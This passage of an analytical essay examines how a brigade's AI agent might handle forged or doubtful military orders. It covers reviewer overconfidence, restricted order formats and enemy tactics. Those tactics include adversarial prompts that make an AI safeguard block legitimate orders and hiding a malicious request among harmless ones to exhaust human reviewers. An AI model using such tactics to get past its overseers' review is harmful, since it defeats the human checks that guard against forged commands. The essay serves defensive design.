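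A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising a programming agent were about equally confident in every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests, but not the ones that would have exposed the defects. An officer could make the same mistake by carefully checking a forged order's grid references but not its sender.

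The number of staff needed for review depends partly on how well a system identifies its doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems of nearly equal accuracy. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. None of these studies involved officers handling orders. According to Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, the US Army has tried generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, but its effect on human decision-making is still unexplored.

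### Orders in a restricted language

Freestone also considers making commands more formal. Ordinary orders leave much unsaid, such as that a unit should avoid casualties, and a machine can't recover those assumptions from the words alone. Researchers have proposed a battle management language, in which every expression would have one meaning. Freestone finds that no such language yet works for communicating both with people and with machines. Users can instead fill in a form with fixed fields.

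A form mainly reduces *H* by limiting what a forger can change, as with the field that accepts only a crossing time. It does little to establish *p*, because an enemy who knows the format can fill it in correctly. It also makes confirmation quicker, because the division can check a few fields by telephone instead of a page of text.

Freestone likens the required training to learning a programming language, and warns that even restricted formats don't fully prevent attacks. As with fixed sensor records, the brigade would also lose any information the format had no place for. Freestone would go further and bar agents from issuing orders or dealing directly with command systems, which would stop the brigade's agent from doing much of what it was meant to do.

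The US military is also pursuing a less restrictive approach. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* reports a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns plain language into tasks for several autonomous vehicles. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Weapons Group, said commanders should be able to work as they already do, without clicking through menus. Software could combine the two approaches by translating a spoken order into a form for the commander to approve.

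### Making genuine orders look false

These precautions give an enemy a reason to create doubt. Suppose the division sends 30 genuine orders a day and the agent can't distinguish them from forgeries. A single forgery would lower *p* to 30/31, or 0.97, which is too low for the crossing. Eight would lower it to 30/38, or 0.79, and the agent would also stop redirecting trucks on the division's orders. The enemy could delay the brigade even if the agent obeyed none of the forgeries. Confirming all 38 orders by telephone, at five minutes each, would take staff more than three hours.

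The enemy could also make individual orders look hostile. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can make a model's safeguards block legitimate requests by using adversarial prompts or tampering with training. The researchers used public datasets, but a headquarters could have the same problem, as when the attached intercept makes a filter discard the division's order. Under the low-water-mark rule, an enemy could do something similar just by getting the agent to read an intercept.

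An enemy can also exploit human approval. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious request among harmless ones. When the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless requests gave the attack a 40% chance of approval. When it referred 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless requests. This is another reason for the brigade to let the agent make reversible changes without asking, so that officers are still alert when a doubtful order to move troops arrives.

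Keeping separate estimates of *p* for signed and unsigned orders would also help. Unsigned forgeries would no longer reduce confidence in signed orders. To reduce it, the enemy would have to steal a key or damage the real messages, and the division could resend a damaged one.

The brigade also needs a rule for when it can't reach the division. The agent might keep following the last confirmed order while preparing for the new one, and an officer would decide by a set time whether to cross. If the agent always waited for confirmation, an enemy could stop the brigade by cutting one telephone line. The deadline should depend on how quickly *L* grows.
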